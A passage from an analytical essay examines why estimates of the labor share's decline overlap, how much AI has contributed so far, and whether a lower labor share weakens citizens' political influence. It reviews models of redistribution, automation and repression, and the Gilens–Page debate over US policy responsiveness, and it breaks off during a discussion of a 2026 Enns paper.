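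### Why the explanations add up to too much

Grossman and Oberfield estimate that the effects studies have claimed easily add up to three or four times the actual fall in the labor share. For example, Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute half of the global decline to cheaper investment goods, and Barkai attributes most of the US decline to industry concentration. Another study attributes 59 percent of the US decline since 1980 to an aging workforce that changes jobs less often.

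Explanations for the fall in the labor share overlap, partly because researchers often describe the same event at different stages. For example, better software that favors large firms could lead them to replace some workers, gain market share, charge higher markups and become harder for unions to organize. Four studies could each find a real effect, from automation, concentration, markups or weaker unions, but adding up their estimates would count the effect of the software four times.

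Another reason is that most studies compare firms, industries or regions. If a technology makes workers 10 percent more productive in an economy where machines are poor substitutes for people, the first firm to adopt it needs fewer workers and pays them the going wage, so its labor share falls. Once every firm has the technology, competition for workers pushes wages up, and in the long run the overall labor share returns to where it started. A comparison of early and late adopters measures only the initial fall.

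This is probably a large problem for studies of automation. David Autor and Anna Salomons (2018) used differences in productivity growth between industries to estimate that automation lowered the labor share by about 7 points, from an initial 67 percent, in 19 countries between 1970 and 2007. Grossman and Oberfield calculated what the same regression would show if technology had no lasting effect on the overall share. They got a coefficient of −0.54, close to the −0.58 that Autor and Salomons reported. The regression therefore can't show whether automation lowered the labor share.

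Publication bias may inflate the combined estimate of the forces that lower the labor share. Economists trying to explain a decline have little reason to study forces that raise the labor share, such as the invention of new kinds of work for people. If the downward forces are as strong as published estimates suggest, upward forces must be offsetting part of their effect.

### What each cause would mean politically

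Of the causes, efficient automation best fits the idea of decoupling, because machines do a growing proportion of the tasks and firms can produce more with fewer people. It is also the most compatible with rising wages, so workers could lose leverage over firms and the state without a drop in living standards as a warning.

Higher markups do little to reduce firms' need for workers. A company that raises its prices 13 percent above cost still needs its welders, and a strike would cost it more because it has more profit to lose. The political risk is closer to elite capture, since the extra money goes to the owners of a few firms that have good reasons to lobby against competition policy. Stricter competition policy could also reverse the rise in markups, whereas the spread of a technology that everyone knows how to use is harder to reverse.

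Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people's interests partly because they need people, which they call implicit alignment. If lost bargaining power caused the labor share to fall, workers lost income while firms needed their labor about as much as before. Being needed was then never enough to protect workers, who also depended a good deal on organizations that could use that need to secure pay. Implicit alignment would therefore be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, even in an economy without AI.

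For a national government, imports resemble automation in some ways. A factory that has moved abroad employs nobody who can strike or pay income tax at home. But its owners still depend on human workers, who can organize in the new country. The home government can also use tariffs or subsidies to bring some of the work back.

Grossman and Oberfield's doubts apply to all of these explanations. If better software produced automation, concentration and weaker unions together, their political effects would also occur together. But researchers cannot yet treat the fall in the labor share as a measure of how much less the economy needs people.

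### AI's contribution so far

Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and code, can't have caused most of the US decline since 2000. About two thirds of the decline had happened by 2017, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Unless other forces were pushing the labor share up, generative AI accounts for at most the 3.5 points lost since 2017, and probably less.

Some economists think the true figure is close to zero. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reported the views of Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, after the government first published its record low for the second quarter of 2026. Daco said the productivity gains behind the low largely predate the AI boom. He credited a decade of older automation, companies hiring less after the pandemic, and capital spending. He thinks AI has so far mostly concentrated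 the gains in fewer firms. This is one forecaster's reading of national data, not a statistical test, but the timing supports it.

In February 2026, Reuters columnist Jamie McGeever similarly listed weaker bargaining power, technology and globalization as long-running causes. Amazon and other large companies were cutting tens of thousands of jobs while four technology firms planned to spend about $650 billion on AI that year. McGeever wrote that it was unclear how many of the cuts had anything to do with AI. A company can also cut staff to help pay for data centers, without AI taking over the work those employees did.

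Spending on AI servers has raised measured output less than its size suggests. According to Roytburg, US net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. GDP counts an imported server as investment and then subtracts it as an import, so buying one adds nothing to the total. The labor share would fall later, if the servers bring in a lot of revenue and few people are needed to run them.

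The best direct measurement of AI's effect on the labor share comes from Europe and covers an earlier kind of AI. *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2025) uses data on 273 regions from 2000 to 2017 to test whether the labor share fell more in regions that accumulated more AI patent applications per worker. The applications were filed with the European Patent Office for technologies such as machine learning and speech recognition. The regressions compare each region with its own past, remove shocks common to all regions in a given year, and control for productivity, investment and research spending. Some also control for other patents.

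Minniti and colleagues report that doubling AI patents per worker lowers the labor share by 0.5 to 1.6 percent, though their coefficients of −0.005 and −0.016 imply a decline of about 0.3 to 1.1 percent. They estimate that AI lowered the labor share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points over the whole period, when the share averaged 52 percent. Patents in other fields, including older information technology, were associated with a higher labor share, so the result doesn't simply reflect a lower labor share in inventive regions.

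The losses were somewhat larger for workers with medium or high levels of education than for the least educated. The more educated groups lost mainly through pay, since their share of jobs didn't change. Low-skilled workers' share of jobs rose slightly, although that estimate is only weakly significant. In a follow-up study, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2026) found that AI innovation lowered the wage cost of high-skilled workers relative to low-skilled workers by nearly 7 percent on average, about half through pay and half through employment. Most of the effect came from countries that specialize in AI. So AI may narrow the gaps among workers while moving income from workers as a group to owners, whereas industrial robots seem to have widened wage gaps.

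Several things limit how far these numbers can be generalized. Patents record where companies develop AI, but a firm in Munich may sell its software to employers all over the world, so the regressions could miss much of the effect of using it. The typical region had less than one AI patent per million workers. As described above, the comparison between regions also leaves out wage changes that affect every region at once. The 2025 study's data end five years before ChatGPT, at a time when AI could do far fewer of the tasks that people do for a living.

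## How a lower labor share could weaken citizens' political influence

In the best-known economic model of voting on taxes, voters choose more redistribution when ordinary people receive a smaller share of market income. A lower labor share therefore doesn't automatically reduce citizens' political influence, and anyone who expects their influence to fall has to explain why voters wouldn't get that redistribution.

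### Why democracy might correct the fall

In the model Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard published in 1981, everybody pays the same proportion of their income in tax and the government divides the revenue equally, so anyone who earns less than the average gets back more than they pay. The median voter usually earns less than the average because a few very large incomes raise the average but not the median. Parties need the median voter's support to win, so they promise the tax rate that voter wants, as *The Struggle with Inequality* (2021) explains.

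Suppose the average income is 100 and the median voter earns 80. At a tax rate t she pays 80t and receives 100t, a gain of 20t. If her income drops to 70 while the average stays at 100, her gain rises to 30t. Taxes also discourage work and investment, which limits the tax rate she wants. If that costs each person 50t², her net gain is largest at a tax rate of 20 percent before the drop and 30 percent after it.

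A falling labor share has this effect only if few people own capital. In an economy with an average income of 100, a median voter might earn 80 percent of average pay. If the labor share falls from 60 to 53 percent and she owns no capital, her income falls from 48 to 42.4 and she wants higher taxes. If she instead owns an average amount of capital, perhaps through a pension fund, her income rises from 88 to 89.4 and she wants slightly lower taxes.

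Kreamer's *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* reaches a similar result with a task model of automation. When the majority can vote for payments to workers, the best long-run policy is to tax capital more heavily than labor and use the revenue for a partial basic income.

Real governments may not behave this way. Vindigni (2024), in *Factor Shares, Redistribution and Growth in a Captured Democracy*, cites work by Roberto Perotti (1996) that casts doubt on the model's empirical relevance. One possible reason is that people don't vote for the tax rate that would pay them most. *What is Work For?* (2026) examines why workers who would gain from redistribution vote for right-wing populists, and whether this is partly because of what work gives people besides money. A machinist who wants his trade back may not care much about a transfer payment. A 2022 review by Aina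 Gallego and Thomas Kurer found that people who lose out to new technology most consistently turn against the political status quo, which doesn't necessarily mean they vote for higher taxes on the rich.

The model also leaves out everything that happens between elections. When *Wealth Distribution, Lobbying and Economic Growth* adds lobbying to a similar model, redistribution no longer rises steadily with inequality.

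### Ways influence could fall instead

**Taxes.** The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers who needed money and soldiers for war had to bargain with the people who could supply them, and that citizens gained rights and representation partly through those bargains. The political scientist Margaret Levi argued that people pay taxes more willingly when they trust the ruler to keep promises and other people to pay too. A government that relies on a broad tax base therefore has a reason to keep its promises.

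The recent fall in the labor share would reduce governments' reliance on wage taxes only a little. If a government taxes wages at 30 percent and capital income at 20 percent, a fall in the labor share from 60 to 53 percent lowers the share of its revenue that comes from wages from 69 to 63 percent. Reliance on wage taxes could even increase, because owners can move capital abroad and a government short of revenue may raise taxes on wages instead. It is also unclear how much bargaining power today's wage earners get from paying taxes, since employers deduct the money before workers see it.

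**Strikes.** Workers can put pressure on firms and governments by refusing to work. The labor share is a reasonable guide to how much output a small strike cuts. If output follows the Cobb-Douglas form described earlier and a tenth of workers stay home, output falls by 6.1 percent at a labor share of 60 percent and by 5.4 percent at 53 percent.

The labor share is a poor guide to the power of a general strike, which would stop production completely whether the share is high or low, because machines can't do the remaining tasks. A few crane operators at a port can have enormous leverage while earning a tiny fraction of national income. A lower labor share therefore probably does little to weaken citizens' influence through strikes until machines can cover for the people who walk out, after which the effect could be large.

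Workers lose political influence when unions shrink, even if they are just as numerous and their work is just as needed. Suppose a law would be worth $1,000 a year to each of a million workers and would cost each of a thousand owners $1 million a year. Both sides have the same total at stake, but many workers will leave the campaigning to others because they benefit from the law whether or not they help. The owners are few enough to coordinate more easily. Unions reduce the workers' disadvantage by collecting dues, informing members and getting them to vote.

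Some of the evidence on bargaining power suggests that weaker unions caused the fall in the labor share. If so, workers' income and political influence fell for the same reason, and the lower labor share need not have caused the loss of influence. Other organizations, such as parties or churches, could also do some of the political work that unions do.

Owners with a larger share of income can spend more on politics. Suppose owners spend 1 percent of their income on politics and workers spend 0.1 percent. When the labor share falls from 60 to 53 percent, the owners' share of all political spending rises from 87 to 90 percent. The change is small because owners already did most of the spending.

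Owners also have more to protect. With a total income of 100, each percentage point of tax on capital income costs them 0.40 before the fall and 0.47 after it, so successful lobbying against the tax is worth about 18 percent more to them. *Automation and redistribution* models workers and firms as choosing between using their resources to produce things and using them to gain influence. The group that puts more into politics gets more of its preferred policy, and the economy produces less as a result. Jacobs (2025), in *The rise of the 1% and the fall of the labor share*, describes a feedback loop in which automation moves income to wealthy households, which save more of it. Their savings lower interest rates, which leads firms to automate more.

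Lobbying can also benefit capital owners when the majority gets the tax rate it wants. In *An allegory of the political influence of the top 1%*, everyone votes on a tax rate and shares the proceeds, while capital owners lobby to loosen a price cap on the firm they own. A researcher who looked only at taxes would miss what the owners gained. *Investing in Influence* (2021) concludes that lobbying can keep policy away from what the majority wants, even though competition pulls interest groups toward the center, and that policy moves further away when the groups invest in permanent lobbying operations. But owners often want different policies. Importers and domestic manufacturers, for example, may lobby against each other on tariffs.

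Garfinkel expects automation to make popular anger less dangerous to governments. *Automation and Repression* starts from the possibility that automation makes it more dangerous, because people with low wages have less to lose by rebelling.

### Automation and revolt

Acemoglu and colleagues combine a task model with a game in which workers decide whether to revolt. In the task model, a unit of capital and a worker are equally good at every task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. With 40 units of capital and 60 workers, competing firms automate 40 percent of tasks and produce 100 units of output, of which workers get 60 and capital owners get 40.

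A worker who thinks about joining a revolt faces these payoffs:

| | Revolt succeeds | Revolt fails |
|---|---|---|
| She joins | b − c | −c |
| She stays home | w | w |

Here w is her wage, c is the direct cost of revolting, such as the risk of injury, and b is the satisfaction of taking part in a successful revolt. The model makes b proportional to capital income per worker, so revolt is more attractive when owners are richer. A successful revolt permanently takes everything from the owners.

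The revolt succeeds if the fraction of potential rebels who join exceeds the strength of the regime. Nobody knows that strength exactly, and each worker gets a slightly different signal of it. If everyone knew it, there could be two stable outcomes, one in which people join because everyone else does and one in which nobody moves. The noise leaves only one. A worker whose signal leaves her undecided has no idea whether few or many others will join, so she treats every fraction as equally likely. From this it follows that

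probability that the regime survives = (w + c) ÷ b

In the example, the wage is 1 and capital income per worker is 0.67. If b is six times capital income per worker, or 4, and c is zero, the regime has a 1 in 4 chance of surviving.

A firm that replaces one worker with a machine keeps the savings but barely changes the risk of a revolt, a risk that all owners share. The table shows the results for three levels of automation in the same economy, using the Cobb-Douglas version of the model.

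| Who sets the level of automation | Tasks automated | Output | Wages | Capital income | Chance the regime survives | Owners' expected income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing firms | 40% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 25% | 10.0 |
| Owners as a group, ignoring revolt | 73% | 80 | 22 | 58 | 6% | 3.7 |
| Owners as a group, fearing revolt | 17% | 88 | 73 | 15 | 83% | 12.2 |

Owners who didn't fear revolt would want more automation than the market produces because it lowers wages, even though it also reduces total output. If they fear revolt and can only regulate automation, they want much less of it. Extra capital income increases the incentive to revolt by exactly as much as it benefits the owners, so the two effects cancel and the owners do best by maximizing wages.

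Rulers have sometimes limited machinery for similar reasons. In one story relayed by Acemoglu and colleagues, the emperor Vespasian paid an engineer for a cheap way to move columns but declined to use it so that poor Romans would keep their work. In another, Elizabeth I worried that a knitting machine would ruin her subjects.

Firms could also automate too much for a reason unrelated to revolt. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), replaced workers stop buying firms' products, and each firm bears only a small part of the sales lost through its own layoffs. Sharing profits with workers reduces the excess automation, but a firm gets back in sales only a fraction of each dollar it shares, so no firm has much reason to start.

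### Buying peace or using force

Besides limiting automation, a government that represents owners can keep the peace with public goods, funded by a tax on everyone, or with repression. Repression keeps the chance of a successful revolt low. Acemoglu and colleagues treat its cost as largely fixed because it needs a trained army and police force willing to act against citizens.

The next table compares these options when the capital stock is 40 and when it has grown to 120. Workers value each dollar of public goods at three dollars, and repression costs 65 percent of output and leaves a 5 percent chance of successful revolt. The 65 and 5 percent figures come from one of the paper's examples.

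| Capital | Policy | Tasks automated | Tax rate | Chance the regime survives | Owners' expected income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Public goods | 30% | 35% | 83% | 16.0 |
| 40 | Repression | 95% | n/a | 95% | 14.2 |
| 120 | Public goods | 58% | 42% | 43% | 25.7 |
| 120 | Repression | 98% | n/a | 95% | 40.9 |

Owners prefer public goods to repression when capital is scarce. As capital accumulates, the government automates more tasks, wages make up less of income, and it becomes harder to keep the peace with public goods. The regime becomes less likely to survive even though the tax rate rises. Repression remains as effective as before for the same share of output, so at some level of capital the government switches to it. The repressive government also automates nearly everything, because it no longer has to keep wages up.

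In the long run, owners have a strong incentive to choose repression over public goods. As the economy approaches full automation, the tax needed for public goods approaches half of all income. Owners therefore keep funding public goods permanently only if repression would cost them around half of national output or more, which is far more than any ordinary army and police force costs.

This assumes that the danger of revolt is too great for public goods to remove entirely. If the threat were weak enough, the outcome would be different. For example, if a 10 percent tax were enough to end the danger, owners would prefer it to any repression that cost more than 10 percent of output.

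Even if firms can invent new tasks for workers, the government switches to repression at the same point as before. Firms invent fewer tasks than owners as a group would want, because each firm ignores how new work reduces unrest.

Governments have used both force and compensation. In Mexico, the state used force when miners feared displacement. American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 with new ways to compensate miners, and Brazil used both approaches during land protests in the 1990s. These cases show that governments choose between the two, but they don't show whether more capital affects that choice.

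### When the country starts as a democracy

In an extension, workers are the majority and vote for the highest tax the government can collect. Something limits that rate, such as owners hiding their wealth or investing it abroad. Owners can accept the tax or pay for a coup and then rule by repression. Once capital is abundant, they prefer the coup if

highest tax rate > 1 − (1 − q) × (1 − R)

where R is the proportion of output that repression costs and q is the chance that a revolt succeeds anyway. If repression costs 20 percent of output and q is 5 percent, owners back a coup when democracy can tax them at more than 24 percent. If repression costs 65 percent, the threshold is about 67 percent.

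The redistribution that Meltzer and Richard predict therefore puts the democracy at risk, because taxing capital effectively gives owners more reason to overthrow the government. A government that can't tax them much is safer but does less for its voters. Acemoglu and colleagues add that AI surveillance could make repression easier, which would further lower the threshold for a coup.

In the model, firms automate too much because owners can't coordinate, but a coup would require them to coordinate on something far riskier. If they can't, the same free-rider problem that makes political action difficult for workers would help protect democracy from the owners.

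The assumption that workers own no capital also matters. If workers in the first example owned a quarter of it, would lose their dividends by revolting, and could gain only the remaining capital income, the regime's chance of survival would rise from 25 to 39 percent. If everyone owned the same amount, there would be no separate class of owners for the government to represent. Broad ownership therefore weakens the case for repression, though Acemoglu and colleagues don't model it.

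The main result still holds if the whole population pays for repression, if only owners pay for public goods, or if owners never want more automation than the market provides. But all these versions assume that repression works equally well no matter how poor and angry workers become. If a government needed more force as wages fell, or if soldiers sympathized with their families, repression would also become more expensive as automation increased, and it could lose its advantage.

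The paper leaves lobbying and campaign contributions for future work, but notes that they could prevent a coup by making democracy cheaper for owners. Such influence may be more relevant to rich countries today than a coup.

### Voting, lobbying and the speed of automation

In the coup model, workers vote on taxes but not on automation. *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (Jacobs and Zamparelli, 2025) instead models a political system that chooses how much to automate. A household's preferred level of automation depends on how much of its income comes from capital and how much from work. If wealth is more concentrated than labor income, majority rule produces less automation than a competitive market would, while a system with one vote per dollar may produce more than is efficient. Both gaps widen as wealth becomes more concentrated.

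In the economy with 40 units of capital and 60 workers, a voter with an average wage and no capital would want to automate 17 percent of tasks, which gives a labor share of 83 percent. If she owned half the average amount of capital, she would want to automate 27 percent, and someone who lived entirely on capital income would want to automate 73 percent. Jacobs and Zamparelli also find large shifts in the labor share between political systems when they fit their own model to US data.

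This reverses the usual argument, because if politics decides how much firms automate, a low labor share may result from workers losing influence. They also find that, under plausible conditions, a competitive market automates more than is best for social welfare, so the majority's preference for slower automation isn't necessarily a mistake. But majorities rarely vote on automation directly, and a country that restricts it may lose business to one that doesn't. In Roy and Saha's (2025) model, as Acemoglu and colleagues describe it, workers with different skills vote on automation and redistribution together. They choose either maximum automation with redistribution or moderate automation without it, depending on how productive the machines are.

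Vindigni's model of captured democracy combines majority rule with the political influence of money. A few capitalists own all the capital, and everyone else lives on wages. The government taxes capital and spends the revenue on public goods that make production more efficient and raise wages. Both classes want some taxation, but workers want more. In one numerical example, capitalists prefer an annual tax of 4 percent of the capital stock and workers prefer 6.7 percent. Compared with the capitalists' preferred rate, the workers' rate raises wages by 29 percent for a given amount of capital but lowers annual economic growth from 1.0 percent to 0.7 percent.

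In Vindigni's model, workers have the votes, so the tax rate starts at the level they prefer. Capitalists then lobby to lower it. As they accumulate capital, they have more to lose from taxes and spend more on lobbying, until the rate reaches the level they want. This happens without a coup, and workers keep the right to vote. Vindigni distinguishes legal power, which comes from the constitution, from power bought with money, which gradually outweighs legal power in the model.

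In Vindigni's model, the production function fixes workers' share of pre-tax income, but the absolute growth of capital is enough to weaken workers politically. If Vindigni is right, workers can lose political influence even when the labor share is stable, and the recent American decline in that share isn't needed to explain a political tilt toward the rich.

Vindigni's results depend largely on two assumptions. He assumes that workers can't organize, even in unions, and that lobbying lowers taxes by an amount set by an equation, without modeling how politicians respond to money. He also warns that his finding that lobbying speeds up growth is specific to the model. Firms can use the same influence to block competitors, which would slow growth.

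### Which workers the economy needs

The models above mostly treat workers as one group, but Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, argues that democracy has depended on what kind of workers firms needed. The first factories in Britain replaced artisans with unskilled workers who each did one simple task. Workers' share of national income fell from about 60 percent in 1800 to 45 percent by 1845, a larger but slower decline than the recent American one. Factories needed huge numbers of workers, but each was easy to replace, and elites refused to give most of them the vote. By 1914 only about a fifth of independent states had competitive elections in which all men could vote.

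Electric motors and assembly lines changed this. Factories needed people who could read instructions and repair machines, and large companies needed clerks and managers. The average annual wage in the American car industry rose from $802 in 1914 to more than $1,600 in 1924. Incomes became more equal, and Boix argues that owners then had less to fear from universal suffrage.

Computers have replaced many middle-skill workers and raised demand for the most educated. The share of working-age Americans in routine jobs fell from almost 45 percent in the mid-1980s to 31 percent in 2014. In Western Europe, mainstream parties won votes from 70 percent of the potential electorate until 1970, but from 45 percent by 2010. Yet Boix finds little evidence that democracy is breaking down in rich countries.

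Boix attributes this to prosperity. Poorer voters moderate their demands in return for growth, and extra money matters less to people who already have a lot, so the rich lose less by accepting taxes than by fighting democracy. In data on countries from 1900 to 2017, democracy is more common where incomes are higher and more equal, and inequality does less harm to it in richer countries. These findings are correlations. Boix also cautions against treating the effects of technology as inevitable, because governments can respond with policies such as compensatory spending.

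Boix's reasoning leads to a different worry about AI. If AI replaces only some workers, much depends on whether the others can learn the skills that are still needed. If it replaces everyone, the conflict is between owners and the rest, and the outcome depends on who owns the machines. Cheap AI might let many people run small automated businesses, while high barriers would leave ownership with a few. Companies might also move automated factories from poorer countries back to their customers in rich ones. The poorer countries would then lose growth, which in Boix's data makes democracy better able to withstand inequality.

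### Predictions that separate the theories

Several of these theories are consistent with a country's labor share falling while its policy favors the rich, but they differ in their other predictions.

| Theory | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Meltzer and Richard | Taxes and transfers rise as the median voter falls further behind the average | Redistribution stays flat or falls as that gap widens |
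| Dependence on workers' taxes | Policy follows workers less as their taxes supply less of the revenue | Governments that rely heavily on taxes from pay ignore workers just as much |
| Lost strike power and unions | Influence falls most where machines can replace strikers or membership drops | Influence falls equally where unions stay strong |
| Vindigni | Lobbying grows with capital and capital taxes fall, even if the labor share is stable | Capital taxes hold steady as capital and lobbying grow |
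| Acemoglu and colleagues | Unrest rises with automation, and governments eventually move from public goods to force | Highly automated countries keep the peace mainly through public spending |
| Jacobs and Zamparelli | Countries where the majority has more power automate less and have higher labor shares | Power shifts toward the majority without any effect on automation |
| Boix | Inequality threatens democracy mainly in poorer countries | Rich democracies break down as inequality grows |

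Timing would also help distinguish these explanations. If lost income causes lost influence, the labor share should fall before policy moves away from workers. The reverse order would fit Jacobs and Zamparelli better. If weaker unions cause both, union membership should fall first.

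## Whose preferences predict policy in the United States

Meltzer and Richard's model implies that American policy follows the preferences of the median voter, while Vindigni's implies that it shifts toward those of capital owners. Most of the evidence on which model is more accurate comes from a single dataset, which the political scientist Martin Gilens built and used in his book *Affluence and Influence* (2012). The dataset became famous in 2014, when Gilens and Page reported in *Testing Theories of American Politics* that economic elites and business groups have a substantial independent effect on federal policy, while average citizens have little or none. Journalists called the United States an oligarchy, a conclusion that Gilens and Page did not draw.

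### From survey questions to coefficients

Gilens found 1,923 questions in national surveys from 1981 to 2002 that asked people whether they favored or opposed a specific change in federal policy. He dropped those without an income breakdown, those about constitutional amendments or Supreme Court rulings, and those where the government made only a partial or ambiguous change, which left 1,779.

Income brackets differ between surveys, so for each question Gilens fitted a curve relating income to support and used it to estimate support at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles. The 50th percentile represents the average citizen, and the 90th, a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, represents economic elites.

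Gilens and his assistants then went through news accounts, government data and congressional records to see whether the government made each change within four years of the survey. It did so in 588 cases, or 33 percent. They also noted which of 43 powerful interest groups and industries took a side, and computed

interest-group alignment = ln(groups in favor + 1) − ln(groups against + 1)

Groups with a mild position count half, and the logarithm makes the first group on a side matter more than the tenth.

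The last step is a regression, which estimates how much the chance of adoption rises with each group's support. In the 2012 book, Gilens first ran it separately for each income group on all the proposals and got a coefficient of 0.49 for the affluent and 0.31 for the poor. He then kept only the 723 proposals on which these two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points, and got 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor. With these last coefficients, a rise in affluent support from 20 to 80 percent multiplies the odds of adoption by about 3.6, and the same rise among the poor multiplies them by 1.06.

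Gilens and Page used a different scale and put average citizens, the affluent and interest groups into one regression.

| Whose support | Coefficient when tested alone | Coefficient when tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

With the other groups held neutral, a proposal that one in five affluent people support has about an 18 percent chance of adoption, compared with about 45 percent for one that four in five support. The chance rises from 16 to 47 percent as interest groups move from strong opposition to strong support, but stays near 30 percent whether few or many average citizens support the proposal.

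Policy change was hard to achieve for every group in these data. Proposals with narrow public majorities passed about 30 percent of the time, and those with 80 percent support passed only about 43 percent of the time. Even when both the affluent and interest groups strongly favored a change, it had only a 56 percent chance of passing. Either chamber of Congress, the president or the Senate's own rules can stop a bill, so a group that prefers the status quo usually gets its way regardless of its influence. Support from the public, the affluent and interest groups together explains only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes.

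### Two groups that mostly agree

Across the 1,779 proposals, support among middle-income Americans and support among the affluent have a correlation of 0.94. Gilens and Page estimated that 17 percent of what the two measures share is survey error that affects both groups, and correcting for it lowers the correlation to 0.78. All the results in the last column of the table depend on that correction.

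A little algebra shows why. Interest-group positions are almost unrelated to either group's preferences, so they can be left aside. If the middle and the affluent vary equally in their support, and r is the correlation between them, then

middle's coefficient alone = middle's own effect + r × affluent effect

affluent coefficient alone = affluent effect + r × middle's own effect

Solving these with 0.64, 0.81 and r = 0.78 gives 0.02 for the middle and 0.79 for the affluent, almost exactly what Gilens and Page reported. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

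difference between the two effects = difference between the coefficients alone ÷ (1 − r)

which is 0.17 ÷ 0.22, or 0.77. The regression multiplies a small gap by about four and a half. The next table keeps 0.64 and 0.81 fixed and changes only the correlation.

| Assumed correlation | Effect of the middle | Effect of the affluent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
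| 0.85 | −0.17 | 0.96 |
| 0.94 | −1.04 | 1.79 |

Without the correction, the estimated effect of the middle's preferences is strongly negative, as if politicians did the opposite of what average people want. Gilens and Page adopted the correction because that result was implausible, but their finding of "little or no influence" depends heavily on how large the correction is.

Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, used simulations to argue that the method can't separate the two groups. In simulated data where the middle had a true coefficient of about 0.4, the method still put it near zero in more than 20 percent of trials. Gilens reran the code and traced the result to how it built the data. The program turned a continuous outcome into a yes or no, which shrank the true coefficient from 0.41 to 0.30. It then discarded about 95 percent of the simulated datasets, and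 the average estimate in the rest was only 0.11. Without those two steps, fewer than 1 percent of runs produced a near-zero estimate.

Gilens has the stronger argument here, though his rerun somewhat favors his own method because the real outcome is a yes or no. The algebra also supports him, since an effect of 0.41 for the middle and 0.76 for the affluent would put the middle's coefficient at about 1.0 when its preferences are the only predictor, instead of 0.64. He was right that correlated predictors make estimates less precise without biasing them, and his standard errors of 0.08 already account for that. They don't account for doubt about the correction, which is the larger uncertainty.

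*Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (2021), a systematic review of this literature, describes a related objection from the political scientist James Stimson. Richer people tend to know more about politics, so surveys may measure their views with less noise. When two variables are nearly identical, a regression attributes most of the effect to the one measured more accurately. Gilens estimated that the error is about the same in all income groups, but the regression magnifies even small differences. If noise lowered only the middle group's coefficient by 0.05, the estimated gap between the groups would grow by more than 0.2.

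### Who wins when majorities disagree

*When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) avoids the regression by looking only at proposals in Gilens's data on which the middle and the rich (the 50th and 90th income percentiles) took opposite sides. Majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or 90 percent, and disagreed on 185.

| | Passed | Failed | Adoption rate |
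|---|---|---|---|
| Middle in favor, rich opposed (78) | 20 | 58 | 26% |
| Rich in favor, middle opposed (107) | 40 | 67 | 37% |

The rich got the outcome they wanted 98 times (53 percent), with 40 proposals they liked passing and 58 they disliked failing. The middle got the outcome they wanted 87 times (47 percent), with 20 proposals they liked passing and 67 they disliked failing. A split like that could easily be chance. Bashir found the same 47 percent and took it as evidence against the claim that average citizens generally lose to elites.

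The win count understates the advantage of the rich, because they wanted change more often than the middle did, and change usually fails. If politicians had ignored both groups and passed 32 percent of the proposals each one favored, which was the overall rate, the rich would have won on about 87 of the 185 proposals and the middle on about 98. The actual result was the reverse. Adoption rates are therefore a better comparison, and proposals favored by the rich had a rate 12 percentage points higher than those favored by the middle. Branham and colleagues report this difference as just significant, with a p-value of 0.05, though a standard two-sided test gives about 0.09.

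When the rich and the poor disagree, proposals that the poor favor pass less often than those that the rich favor. Added together, the counts that Branham and colleagues give for all three income groups show that 68 of 188 proposals (36 percent) passed when the rich favored them and the poor opposed them, compared with 24 of 124 (19 percent) when the poor favored them and the rich opposed them. That 19 percent is lower than the 24 percent for proposals that majorities of all three groups opposed.

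Only 35 of the 185 disagreements between the rich and the middle class concerned the budget, taxes, or the economy and labor, and the rich won 20 of those. Rich people also tend to be more educated, which moves some of their views to the left. For example, they favored access to the abortion pill RU-486 while the middle class opposed it, and the policy changed. Of the proposals that the rich got through over middle-class opposition, Branham and colleagues could classify 15 as moving policy in a conservative direction and 8 in a liberal one. In 22 years, the middle class never got a conservative measure passed against the rich.

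Thirty-five economic disputes are too few to show whether workers lose on the issues the labor share argument is about. The number of independent cases is even smaller, because the dataset counts repeated questions as separate proposals. Bashir found at least nine questions about NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, each recorded as a win for the wealthy.

### Getting what you want without influence

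In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), the political scientist Peter Enns drew a more optimistic conclusion from the overlap. He argued that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle and ignored the affluent, even on issues where the two groups' support differs. Suppose the affluent support three proposals at 80, 60 and 40 percent, and the middle supports them at 65, 45 and 25 percent. The groups are 15 points apart on each proposal but rank the three in the same order, so a Congress that listened only to the affluent would first pass the proposal the middle also likes best.

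Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, doesn't dispute that average citizens often get the policies they favor, but he calls coincidental representation a "pale, counterfeit, simulacrum of democracy". He also points out that when preferences differ, the affluent are twice as likely to see the policies they strongly favor adopted. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, replied that this comparison covers 5.1 percent of the data. If the middle had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004, or 1.1 percent of the total, would have been different.

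Enns describes policy congruence and Gilens describes policy responsiveness, so both can be right. Congruence and responsiveness differ when preferences change. If middle-income Americans get the policies they want only because the affluent want them too, they have no way to get those policies once the affluent stop wanting them.

This matters a good deal for the argument about labor share because the overlap in preferences comes from a period when most people at the 90th percentile also lived on their pay. If much income moved from work to ownership, the interests of the two groups might diverge, and a public that had relied on the overlap would find out how little influence it had. Twenty outcomes is also not necessarily a small number, because a count gives a tax overhaul the same weight as a minor program.

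### A statistical trap in the preference gaps

The newest test is also the most damaging to Gilens's 2012 result. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, reproduced the coefficients of 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor, then showed that the coefficient for the poor is partly an artifact of analyzing only proposals on which the two groups differ. The cause is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two subsets of the data disappears when they are combined.

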